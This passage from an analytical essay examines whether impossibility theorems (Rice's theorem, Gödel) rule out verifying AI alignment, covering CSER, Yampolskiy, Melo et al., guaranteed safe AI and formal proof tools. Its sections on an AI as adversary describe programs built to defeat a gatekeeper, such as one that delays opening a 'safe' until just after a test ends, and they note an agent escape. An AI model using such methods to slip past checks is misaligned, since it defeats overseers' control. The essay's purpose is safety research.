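The opening disagreement is about what institutions can achieve, and no theorem in this section settles it. Yudkowsky could accept every theorem on debate and still doubt that anyone will meet the theorems' assumptions in time. Irving can accept that no verifier handles every program, because debate needs good arguments only for the questions people actually ask.

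## The critics' case that results about all programs say little about one

Critics of the impossibility theorems accept that every verifier fails on some program, but reply that a verifier may still succeed on the one somebody wants to run. Irving's case for debate is similar, since it requires good arguments only for the questions people actually ask.

### Arbitrary programs and particular programs

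Many popular summaries of the 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues presented it as proof that nobody could design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge objected to this reading. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that a similar argument would make all software unpredictable. Yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Engineers reason reliably about far larger programs every day, and formal verification has even guaranteed that an operating system was correctly implemented.

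According to CSER, the mistake is to move from arbitrary programs to particular ones. No procedure can take any mathematical statement and either prove or refute it, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The two claims differ in the order of "every" and "some":

- Rice's theorem: for every verifier there is some program that it judges wrongly or not at all.
- What an argument against one system would need: there is some program, namely this system, that every verifier judges wrongly or not at all.

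The second claim does not follow from the first and, as explained earlier, is false for every program. A sensible version would have to concern whether anyone can justify a verdict on the program, which Rice's theorem does not cover.

CSER's analogy gives no reason to think that anyone could find a proof of safety for a given AI system, though one may exist. Pythagoras' theorem is a particular statement that people already know how to prove. Goldbach's conjecture is also a particular statement, and the program that opens the safe at a counterexample is a particular program, but no one has proved the conjecture or found a counterexample.

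CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This is plausible for software that people write to be understood and maintained, but less convincing for programs that nobody designed. The five-state Turing machines still unresolved in 2021 came from a list of all such machines, and they took years to settle even though nobody had built them to be difficult. Trained networks also have no designer who chose each part.

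Alfonseca and colleagues tried to apply the general result to a single system by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program as a subroutine. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not do this, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle. Developers have not adopted the restriction, however, and Pérez-Acle's paper starts from language models that write code and submit it for execution.

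CSER does not expect AI systems to be predictable in practice. It says their programs can be complex and have unintended consequences, and regards this as a potentially great source of risk.

### Narrower classes and weaker guarantees

Some people on internet forums argue more bluntly that no AI built with current methods can be aligned, because a trained network is a set of numbers that nobody has interpreted and Rice's theorem rules out proving anything non-trivial about an arbitrary program.

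Forum critics reply that this confuses being aligned with being provably aligned, since a system that nobody can certify may still behave well. They add that researchers might gather evidence short of proof, such as showing that a training method tends to favour certain kinds of system or estimating how often a system fails, without deciding anything about all programs.

Another reply is that training produces a much narrower class than all programs, and a question that is undecidable in general can be easy for a narrower class. This is true, but narrowing the class does not always make the question decidable. Take one fixed program u that can run any other program, and consider only the programs that run u on some input w and open the safe if u halts. These programs differ only in w, but no algorithm can decide which of them open the safe.

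An undecidability proof applies to a class of programs only if the class contains the programs that the proof needs. Showing that safety is undecidable for a class requires an algorithm that turns any program e and input w into a member of the class that is safe exactly when e never halts on w. For the class of all programs, the algorithm only has to join pieces of program text. For the class of systems that a training method produces, the algorithm would have to make training produce a network with this behaviour for every e and w. None of the impossibility papers provides such an algorithm.

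### Theorems from other fields

Critics also complain that many impossibility proofs start from assumptions too strong to matter. Their usual example is the work of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has collected impossibility results from control theory, economics, cybersecurity, philosophy and other fields. *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, by Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen, summarises his argument that people cannot permanently control an AI more intelligent than they are.

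The summary applies Rice's theorem on the grounds that safety is "the most non-trivial property possible". But in that theorem a property is either trivial or non-trivial, so no property can be more non-trivial than another. CSER's objection about arbitrary programs also applies here.

Under the Good Regulator Theorem in control theory, anything that regulates a system well has to model it. Yampolskiy and colleagues infer that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one. However, a regulator may need to model only what it regulates. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without modelling how the boiler burns gas.

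The summary also offers a paradox in which someone orders an AI to "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow the order. This shows that no system can carry out every order people can express. But the same is true of a human assistant or a very simple machine, and a system that rejects contradictory orders could still be safe.

The paradox concerns one extreme, an AI that follows every explicit order. At the other extreme, the AI makes all the decisions. Yampolskiy and colleagues say that arrangements in between trade control against safety "without guaranteeing either". One commenter, who agreed that controlling superintelligence is a severe problem, objected that they dismiss every intermediate arrangement without an argument. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought the summary highlighted some of the weakest parts of Yampolskiy's paper and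 undersold its survey of results from other fields.

Yampolskiy and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which did not stop mathematicians from working, and argue that more effort can make AI safer even if it never becomes completely safe.

### How often random programs defeat a test

If the programs that defeat a test are rare, the test may be good enough in practice. Pérez-Acle's simulations measure how rare they are on a simple machine whose instructions add or subtract one, compare, jump, publish a value, return an answer or open the safe. One experiment ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions that use two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe program opened the safe by step 6, so an eight-step test classified every program correctly.

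The larger experiment drew 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6% were unsafe, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none of them. Most violations came early, even among the longest programs, where half of the unsafe ones had opened the safe by step 6 and 99.9% by step 33. Since there were about 35,000 unsafe programs, tests of this length probably miss fewer than one in 10,000 unsafe programs drawn this way.

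That estimate covers only programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could determine. The simulation labelled a program if its run halted or provably repeated itself, or if a simple feature of the code showed whether it would open the safe, such as the absence of any instruction to do so. Excluding the rest from the error counts avoids wrong labels, but it also removes the programs most likely to be difficult. A program that opened the safe only after the labelling run had ended would not count as a miss.

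Longer tests also did not remove every kind of error. For confidentiality, the test compared what a program published for each value of the secret bit. From 64 steps upwards, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and the rate did not fall as the test grew longer. It wrongly rejected 5,433 programs at 1,024 steps and 5,434 at 4,096. All of them published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

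The results are very different when the program is an adversary. Pérez-Acle wrote a generator that takes a gatekeeper's code and produces a program to defeat it. The program reconstructs its own code, asks the gatekeeper whether it will open the safe within T steps, and does the opposite of the verdict. Pérez-Acle tried this against eight gatekeepers, with eight values of T from 8 to 1,024:

| Gatekeeper | Correct verdicts on its own adversary |
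|---|---|
| Runs the program for all T steps | 8 of 8 |
| Runs it for T/2 steps | 0 of 8 |
| Runs it for √T steps | 0 of 8 |
| Looks for the forbidden operation in the code | 0 of 8 |
| Judges by the program's length | 0 of 8 |
| Always permits | 0 of 8 |
| Always forbids | 0 of 8 |
| Flips a coin | 0 of 8 |

The gatekeeper that runs the program for all T steps succeeds because its check takes T + 1 steps. The adversary is still waiting for the verdict when time runs out, so it has not opened the safe. The coin-flipper's score probably reflects the simulations' fixed random seeds, which would let the adversary reproduce the flip. The adversary would guess the verdict correctly only half the time if it could not predict the coin.

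Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is rare for ordinary programs but certain for programs written against the gatekeeper. These adversarial programs were only a few hundred characters long, so they are not hard to write.

### What training selects

Trained networks do not closely resemble either group of programs. They are far larger than 24 instructions, and the danger in a feed-forward network is a rare input rather than a late step. They are also selected rather than drawn at random, since training searches an enormous number of possible weight settings for ones that score well, and developers then test the result.

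A search can find programs that random sampling would almost never turn up. Suppose one program in a million delays its violation until after the test and also scores higher on the task than any safe program. A random sample of 1,000 programs would almost certainly include no such program, but a search that keeps the highest scorer out of a billion would almost certainly return one.

The reliability of a test also depends on what proportion of the candidates are safe. At 24 instructions, Pérez-Acle's eight-step test cleared all the safe programs and 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Because unsafe programs were rare, only about 0.5% of the programs that passed were unsafe. If one candidate in 1,000 had been safe, more than 99% of the programs that passed the same test would have been unsafe. Nobody knows what proportion of advanced AI systems are safe.

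Some forum participants answer CSER by pointing to how developers work. They argue that a useful verifier must handle whatever program training produces, because developers do not choose one program and then look for a proof about it. In their view, this brings back something like the class of all programs. One participant first said that nobody would create programs at random and check each for alignment, then conceded that many people are doing more or less that.

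The reply has some force against tests, but less against proofs. A developer can discard every candidate that a sound verifier fails to certify, and needs only one capable system that passes. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether training ever produces such a system. If training almost never does, the verifier will reject nearly every candidate, and developers will be tempted to deploy an uncertified one.

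### One system, unlimited questions

Even one fixed system can raise infinitely many questions. Suppose an assistant runs any script a user sends and has access to a safe. To determine, for every request, whether the assistant will open the safe, a gatekeeper would have to solve the halting problem, because a request can contain any program.

Certifying the assistant as a whole is a different task, and in this case an easy one. The assistant is unsafe because a user can send it a script that opens the safe. If developers remove its access to the safe, the assistant becomes safe for every request, and nobody has to analyse the scripts.

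Removing access is harder when the thing to protect is the outside world. One forum commenter argues that proving one agent aligned in every situation that matters requires a model of those situations and a criterion for judging each of them. Developers can make the proof easier by weakening the guarantee or simplifying the model, but a proof about the model cannot establish that the model still matches the world. This problem would remain even with a fast and exact verifier for every model, because it does not come from undecidability.

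### When the system is the adversary

CSER's remark that unpredictable programs take deliberate effort is less reassuring if the system being examined can make that effort. An AI could get a harmful program past a test without making the program refer to the gatekeeper. One of Pérez-Acle's templates counts down from a number d and opens the safe at step 2d + 3. With d = 63, it opens the safe at step 129, one step after the end of a 128-step test that missed none of the random programs.

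Tests on random behaviour would probably also have missed the weakness behind the July 2026 escape, because the agents had to combine several vulnerabilities.

A sound verifier that may abstain does better, because it will not certify the countdown program. An adversary could still look for harmful actions that the specification does not forbid.

### Impossibility in public argument

Campaigners have used claims of impossibility to argue for banning advanced AI. One group, Stop AI, wants governments to permanently ban AI that is smarter than humans. Two people previously involved in the group Pause AI launched it in 2024, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Stop AI argues in its proposal that people should never build such an AI because no experiment could show that it will stay safe forever. The group also calls for a US federal agency whose members "must believe the AI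 Control Problem is impossible to solve".

The premise about experiments is correct, but it also applies to every bridge, medicine and computer program. In the proposal, advanced AI differs from these in its risk of human extinction. A high enough risk could justify a ban even if safe AI is possible, but if the risk is very low, the lack of an experimental guarantee adds little to the case for one. The premise also leaves out mathematical proof, which can establish a "never" claim about a precise model.

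No theorem covered so far supports requiring regulators to believe that control is impossible. The theorems limit what verifiers can certify but do not show that an uncertified system is uncontrollable.

*Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a plan to block the company's entrances and plead necessity at trial. A defendant pleading necessity argues that they broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. The activists intended to testify about imminent harms, including extinction. An impossibility theorem would give this defence little support, because it does not show that harm is imminent or even likely.

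Several commenters on the post supported the protest but objected to the reasoning. One wished the group would not tie itself to the claim that extinction is more than 99% likely. Another thought the press release relied on the weak argument "you can't prove it, therefore I'm right". A third accused the campaign's defenders of crankery and of claiming a full mathematical proof that safe AI is impossible. This critic also said that the average item in Yampolskiy's list of impossibility proofs is inconclusive because its premises are too strong.

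Remmelt Ellen, who co-wrote the summary of Yampolskiy's paper, replied in the comments that he had never claimed a mathematical proof. He had described a colleague's argument as formal reasoning and stopped using the word "proof" because readers took it to mean a mathematical one. The argument is that machinery able to maintain itself without people would gradually change its surroundings to suit its components, until humans could no longer survive. The critic answered that semiconductor factories also have failures, but people and automated systems notice and correct them before they build up. Ellen replied that factories depend on a human economy, which limits how much they can harm people, and that a self-sufficient AI would not have this limit. The critic also doubted that an evolutionary argument could justify 99% confidence, since respected scientists often get such arguments wrong.

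People can be very pessimistic about AI without believing alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky lists many reasons to expect disaster, but says none of the difficulties would be impossible to solve with 100 years and unlimited retries. He claims people are not on course to solve them in time, on the first critical try.

### A prize for proving alignment impossible

*If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a post by the forum user jeffs, proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. jeffs argues that if they had found that it would, governments could have secured supplies of uranium and punished anyone who tried to enrich it, and that a clear proof that alignment is impossible would likewise strengthen the case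 for regulation. If no such proof exists, nobody collects the money, and the search may still produce useful ideas about alignment.

Readers suggested that the prize should also reward a proof that alignment is possible, and jeffs agreed. Others expected an impossibility proof to change little, because a company could deny that its system met the assumptions, and most disaster scenarios already involve someone launching a system without proof of safety. One reader pointed out that a result like the halting theorem would not be enough, because people need only one aligned AI. The proof would have to show that nobody can establish the alignment of any AI.

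The comparison with the Manhattan Project supports that objection. The ignition calculation concerned one atmosphere, with a known composition and measurable reaction rates. The scientists could not have decided whether to go ahead based on a theorem that no method can predict ignition for every possible mixture of gases.

The prize would also need a precise question. In a later comment, jeffs suggested asking whether any procedure can extract the complete criteria by which a system will choose its actions, given full access to its design, weights and training history. Read literally, this is easy, because a procedure could print the code and weights, which determine how the system responds to any input. If the procedure has to answer any question about what an arbitrary system will do, Rice's theorem rules it out. An interesting version would have to specify which questions about which systems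 the procedure must answer.

### What a theorem about one system would need

Some impossibility theorems do apply to every individual system. In the discussion of Stop AI, Ellen gives the example of the CAP theorem, which concerns databases spread over several computers. When a fault cuts the network in two, each part must either stop answering some requests or risk giving out-of-date answers. No design avoids this, so engineers choose which failure they prefer. Panigrahy and Sharan similarly prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner all at once. However, the loss they prove is small, and in their main construction it affects programs that refer to the system itself.

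A comparable theorem about verification would show that no system with a certain ability can be certified safe. That ability cannot be simulating any Turing machine, because the harmless simulator described earlier can do this and is easy to certify.

Mathematicians can also prove a limit on verifying one particular program, relative to a fixed set of axioms. Take a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and takes a harmful action if and only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the program is safe. A stronger set of axioms can prove this, and most people who rely on ZFC already believe it. To apply this method to a trained system, someone would have to show that a proof of the system's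 safety would also prove something as strong as the consistency of the axioms.

A safe feed-forward network always has a proof of its safety if it has finitely many possible inputs and a program can check the specification on each one. The proof is a list of the network's outputs on every input. An impossibility theorem about such a network could show only that every proof is too long or too hard to find. It would also have to cover the networks that training typically produces, whereas the NP-hardness proofs behind Agarwal's trilemma use networks with weights chosen to encode a logical problem.

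## The case for building systems that can be verified

Developers can build only systems of a kind that people already know how to verify, instead of taking whatever system training produces and then looking for a proof about it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues argued in a 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, that undecidability is a reason to do this. An expanded version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

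### Systems made from verified parts

Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a judge, a computable function J(i, o) that returns true if output o is acceptable for input i. A system M is aligned if J(i, M(i)) is true for every input i. The judge rejects at least one pair and accepts at least one output for every input, so some systems are aligned and others are not. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every system whether it is aligned.

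Melo and colleagues stress that the theorem concerns arbitrary systems. A developer could instead start with a finite set of components proven to be aligned, and combine them only by operations that preserve alignment. Every system built this way is aligned, and the record of how the developer built it proves this. There are infinitely many such systems, and an algorithm can list them. They conclude that alignment should be "a guaranteed property from the AI architecture".

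The hard part is finding operations that preserve alignment. Some properties are easy to preserve when combining programs. If neither of two programs contains an instruction to open the safe, then neither does the program that runs one after the other. But suppose the judge accepts a number as output only if it is at most one greater than the input. A program that adds one is aligned, but running it twice adds two, which the judge rejects. Melo and colleagues leave finding components and operations for a language model to future work.

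There is some evidence that alignment, in a looser sense, is often lost when agents are combined. Gerrit Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 comparison of single AI agents with organisations of several agents, all built from models trained to follow the same ethical principles. The organisations were better at reaching business goals but did worse on the ethical criteria. This suggests that ordinary teamwork between agents does not preserve alignment, but it does not rule out other operations that would, because nobody had proved the individual agents aligned.

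Melo and colleagues give a construction that works for any model M that always halts. The system runs M on input i to get an output o, then runs the judge on the pair. If the judge accepts, the system returns o. Otherwise, it returns a fallback output that the judge is known to accept for that input. The combined system is aligned regardless of what M does, so nobody has to verify M. Their example is an image classifier whose confidence score can fall outside the range 0 to 1, which they fix by clipping the score to that range.

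Rice's theorem does not rule out this filter, because the filter changes the system's behaviour instead of predicting it. The filter requires an extra computation for every output, and its fallback may be useless to the user. It also needs a judge that is correct, fast enough to run every time, and able to recognise harm in one output at a time. According to Melo and colleagues, the closest method in use is the constitutional classifier, a filter that blocks harmful outputs from language models. It offers no guarantee, because its developers train the judge from examples. Großmann adds that several individually safe responses can together reveal harmful information. A judge that checks only one response at a time would pass them all.

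### What halting buys

The filter works only if M stops, because the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. A single run of a language model stops because developers cap its length. An agent that calls the model, acts on the result and calls it again may go on forever. Melo and colleagues therefore want every AI system to reach a final state within a finite number of steps, and to stay there whatever input it receives. A counter outside the model can enforce this.

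The journal version also suggests building the requirement into the system's objective:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with operating time t. Once C(t) is greater than any available reward, it no longer pays to keep running. This needs an upper limit on R, and it needs a system that really does maximise U. A trained system might pursue some other goal, which is the failure that the paper sets out to prevent. The counter has neither weakness.

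The claim in both versions of the paper that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, though perhaps slow to decide, is too strong. Pérez-Acle proved that a rule covering infinitely many inputs can be undecidable even for programs that halt on every input.

The claim holds once the counter is added. If the system and the judge both stop within a known number of steps T, they can read only a limited part of any input, so a verifier can check the finitely many cases that could affect the result. A known limit on running time is therefore enough for decidability, but a guarantee that the system will eventually stop is not.

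Trying every case may still take far too long. Melo and colleagues describe a verifier that checks a feed-forward network with L input bits by running the judge on all 2^L inputs. They treat 2^80 steps as tractable, but at a billion checks a second, 2^80 checks would take about 38 million years, and an 80-bit input holds only ten characters of plain text.

A system can also be verifiable without ever halting. For example, a program might start a counter at 0, add 2 forever, and open the safe if the counter ever equals 7. The certificate that the safe stays shut is the invariant "the counter is even", and checking it takes three steps: 0 is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 7 is odd. The programmer could supply this invariant along with the program.

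### Programs that arrive with proofs

In proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the host's safety policy. The host checks the proof first and runs the program only if the proof is valid. A supplier who cannot find a proof has to rewrite the program until they can. The host does not need to trust the supplier, because an invalid proof fails the check.

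Some safe programs have no safety proof in the theory the host accepts, so suppliers have to choose programs that do. For example, the program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC is safe if ZFC is consistent, but in that case ZFC cannot prove that it is safe. An online advocate of provably safe AI has argued that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safety property that holds of a system has a formal proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every structure satisfying the axioms.

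Pérez-Acle lists related mechanisms already in use. The Linux kernel, for instance, accepts small extension programs only if its verifier can prove them safe, and so turns away some that are safe. An admission theorem explains what such mechanisms can achieve. Let P be the set of programs that the rule permits, and let O be the part of P that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It may admit or refuse the rest of P as it likes. If A is the set it does admit, the gatekeeper has done its job when

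O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this if and only if some decidable set lies between O and P. A gatekeeper that may keep a program waiting indefinitely can do it if and only if some confirmable set lies between them. A gatekeeper that always decides is a decision procedure for the set it admits. Conversely, given a decidable set between O and P, the gatekeeper can run that set's decision procedure on each program and admit those that pass. The argument for confirmable sets is the same, except that the gatekeeper keeps a program waiting instead of refusing it.

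If O equals P, the gatekeeper must admit every permitted program, and the earlier impossibility results apply in full. If O is smaller, the task can be trivial. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, O consists of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. The gatekeeper can recognise these programs by their form, and they satisfy all three rules on safety, confidentiality and responsiveness.

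Making some programs optional is not always enough. Suppose people can mark any request as mandatory, and the gatekeeper must admit every safe program that carries the mark. The gatekeeper may refuse every unmarked program, but sorting the marked ones is as hard as the original problem. Flipping coins does not help either if the gatekeeper must never admit a forbidden program. Any admission uses only finitely many flips, so a deterministic gatekeeper could search for a sequence of flips that leads to admission.

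The theorem is elementary, and Pérez-Acle credits the case where O equals P to earlier work by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider. It shifts the question from what a verifier can do in general to which programs people actually need. Simple lists can be a poor fit for those needs. In Pérez-Acle's small finite models, the list of models that publish nothing at all contained 35.3% of the three-state models that kept a secret and 10.9% of the five-state ones. For responsiveness, however, a check for loops was exact.

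The programs that an AI system writes seem to be better candidates for such a list than the system itself. A coding model can rewrite a rejected program until a proof succeeds, but a developer whose trained network fails the check has much less information about how to train the next one.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a program's code may leave open what the program does to the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed to cover that as well, with a family of methods that have three components:

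- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world around it, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The world model has to handle both events the modeller can assign a probability to and events whose probability nobody knows. For the second kind, the guarantee has to hold across a range of possible worlds. If W is the set of worlds the model allows, a typical guarantee is that the probability of harm is at most ε in every world in W.

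A warehouse robot moves at up to 2 metres per second and brakes when a person is standing 1 metre ahead. Suppose that in every world the model allows (the set W), the robot starts to brake within 0.1 seconds and slows by at least 4 metres per second every second. It then travels at most 0.2 metres before braking and 2² / (2 × 4) = 0.5 metres while braking, or 0.7 metres in total, so it always stops in time. On a wet floor, where it slows by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs up to 1.2 metres and can hit the person. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this case because W contained no wet floors.

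*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of work on AI agents in the physical world, describes how a verified program with a correct specification can still act unsafely if it misrepresents the current situation or an action does not have the predicted effect. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey citing 163 works, adds that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. For example, a model may make correct predictions for nearly every floor but not for a wet one.

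Most of what researchers have built since 2024 is on the scale of a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a method that turns AI-written robot programs into finite automata and checks them against a safety specification. It also proves that, under stated assumptions, combinations of verified programs meet the specification too. Melo and colleagues need this kind of operation. Another system, the Safety Chip, works more like their filter. It translates constraints from ordinary language into temporal logic, a formal language for claims about "always" and "eventually", and removes any proposed action that would break one. Blocking unsafe actions can also stop an agent from finishing its task.

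For more general systems, the proposal is still a research programme. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) reports that researchers can now train world models whose error they can measure, but presents agents that learn fully verifiable models as a vision for the next generation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) still listed world models with formal guarantees as a topic for research.

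### How much of the world a proof has to cover

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one application, a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that the risk of harm from any sequence it makes stays below a conservative bound. Critics reply that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body together for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares such a proposal to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

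Agustin_Martinez_Suñe pointed out in an online discussion that the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm, so it is inaccurate to describe the approach as promising a failure rate of zero, as some critics do. Allowing some risk does not make the modelling much easier, because to certify that harm has a probability below one in a million, the verifier needs a model that is reliable about events that rare.

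The admission theorem suggests a better design, in which a synthesis machine makes only the sequences on an approved list and does not have to classify every possible one. Proving that it keeps to the list requires no model of the human body. The machine would reject many harmless sequences, including new ones that medical researchers want. The evidence that the listed sequences are harmless would come from laboratories, not from a proof. The list could also go out of date. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps to optimise a harmless protein interaction, after which a pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related one.

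Critics raise a similar difficulty about software. One, who favours proof-carrying code, distinguishes proving that a program behaves as intended from proving that it is no threat to anything else. The first kind of proof covers only the program itself, even if it holds under any attack on the program. Proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet would require a specification that describes all those servers.

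Some advocates of provable safety accept this and want to verify the infrastructure instead. They want cryptography, hardware and operating systems with proofs that a hostile AI cannot break them, so that the proofs need not describe the AI itself. Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but does not think it can replace work on AI safety.

Secure infrastructure would not stop an AI from acting through people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, responded to the suggestion that Guaranteed Safe AI could handle systems able to model and exploit human psychology. The commenter asked how anyone would write a specification that forbids such exploitation, or build a model of human psychology conservative enough for proving that a system meets it. One answer would be to avoid building such systems or to restrict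 them to tasks whose results a machine can check. The commenter asked what share of economically valuable work that would leave.

### Whether anyone can state what alignment is

A verifiable design needs a target to be verified against, and Großmann argues that human values do not provide one. People disagree about what AI systems should do, and even one person's aims can conflict. Even when people agree on a target, it may be hard to find out what they really want or what an action will lead to. The target also changes over time, and AI systems can contribute to the change, which he calls performative target shift. For example, if widespread use of AI makes people more willing to let AI systems act for them, a system that once overstepped its bounds may later meet the standard without having changed.

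Großmann also warns against defining misalignment by its consequences. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system would have been aligned. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system would count as misaligned under a test based on consequences. He concludes that people have to set the alignment target in advance, which a verifier also needs.

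He considers the reply that AI could be aligned with principles produced by a fair process, so that nobody has to settle which values are correct. He finds this more plausible than a single correct value system, but thinks it moves the problem to defining a fair process. He accepts that developers can meet narrow, precise specifications, such as a limit on which actions an agent may take. He thinks guaranteed safe AI still depends on its specification and its world model.

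This is a serious objection to any claim to have verified alignment in the broad sense. But it does not support the impossibility theorems, because they also take the specification as given. Agarwal assumes a φ, Melo and colleagues assume a judge, and Pérez-Acle assumes a fixed rule that the gatekeeper knows.

The two lines of argument do not combine well. If human values do not determine which systems count as aligned, there is no definite set of aligned systems for Rice's theorem to apply to. If they do determine this but nobody can write the answer down, the theorem applies, since it holds for every non-trivial set of functions, whether or not anyone can describe it. But it adds little, because nobody could have begun to write the verifier. The theorems matter most for rules that people can state exactly, such as never opening the safe, and developers can respond to those cases by restricting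 what they build.

### What cheap proofs change

Writing proofs about software used to take experts so long that few projects attempted it. AI models now do much of this work, which makes it more realistic to demand a proof with every program. *SemantEq* (2026) observes that as provers improve, correctness depends less on the proof and more on the statement being proved.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) tests formal verification on two benchmarks in which AI agents fix real issues in software projects. Its pipeline produced a specification, and an implementation proven to meet it, for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and for the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The benchmarks' hidden tests missed around a quarter of the defects that verification caught. Agents given a correct specification solved far more tasks than agents without one, but agents that had to write their own gained nothing because their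 specifications omitted some of the behaviour the issue required.

Some kinds of requirement are much harder to formalise than others. *SpecGuard* (2026) generates Lean specifications from issue descriptions and uses them to settle disputed test assertions in 349 SWE-bench tasks. It certified 55.0% of runs when the issue specified the behaviour in question, and 32.0% when it did not. Among the specified behaviours, the rate was 68.5% for code that tracks a changing state, but 17.8% for code that depends on a complicated algorithm. In an audit of 99 wrong verdicts, 20% came from a faulty or overly narrow specification and 69% from the step that matches the specification to the test.

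A proof checker does not detect when the specification is wrong. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary library in which "IsPrime" means "prime and greater than 3". The library can contain a correct proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumes that "IsPrime" means "prime" will wrongly conclude that this is also true of 2 and 3. Similarly, a proof that a program never calls the function "open_safe" does not show that the program never opens the safe if a second function can also open it.

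Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found such mismatches in practice. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof was therefore no evidence for the argument the user had supplied.

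Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper controls the derivatives of a certain function up to order m by using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker. The researchers accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem but object that it does not verify the written proof.

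That complaint matters less to a gatekeeper than to a mathematician. If the theorem is "this program never opens the safe", any valid proof will do, even one unrelated to the argument the programmer had in mind. The danger is mistranslating the theorem itself or the definitions it uses.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem. Like the other impossibility results, this one applies to a procedure that has to handle every case. Someone writing a specification for one program doesn't need such a procedure, because they can reword an ambiguous sentence.

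Researchers are working on ways to catch mistranslations. *claimcheck* (2026) provides a benchmark of 3,234 pairs, each containing a requirement in ordinary language and a formal version of it, with a label for whether the two match. Average recall across the labels was 8.2 to 9.8 percentage points higher with its judging method than with showing a model the pair and asking once. However, the judge is still a language model and gives its verdict without a proof.

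Another check is to have an AI system formalise the same requirement several times independently and test whether the results are logically equivalent. *SemantEq* points out that any two provable statements imply each other, because a proof of one can ignore the other. By this test, "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to Fermat's last theorem. *SemantEq* therefore inspects each proof to see whether it depends on the other statement. Even then, the formalisations can agree because they contain the same misunderstanding.

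*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes the gap between what people want and what the specification requires from the gap between the model and the world. In pure mathematics the second gap nearly disappears, because the formal system defines everything that matters. Both gaps exist for a robot on a wet floor, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't close either of them.

The specification does not have to match people's intentions exactly, however. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) notes that a formula used as a guarantee only has to be sufficient for the intent, so every system that meets the formula must be one that people would accept. If C is the set of systems that a sound verifier certifies, A the set that meets the formula and I the set that people would accept, then C ⊆ A ⊆ I is enough for safety. For example, a person who tells an assistant not to spend more than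 they can afford could replace this rule with a limit of £10. The assistant would then refuse some purchases that the person could afford, but it would never overspend as long as the person can spare £10, which a proof checker cannot establish.

People can often find a formula for a narrow rule like this one that is strict enough and still leaves the system useful, but nobody has found one for human values as a whole. A formula strict enough to be safe under every reasonable reading of those values might permit little beyond doing nothing, and even doing nothing would be wrong on some readings.

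## How much it matters that real systems are finite

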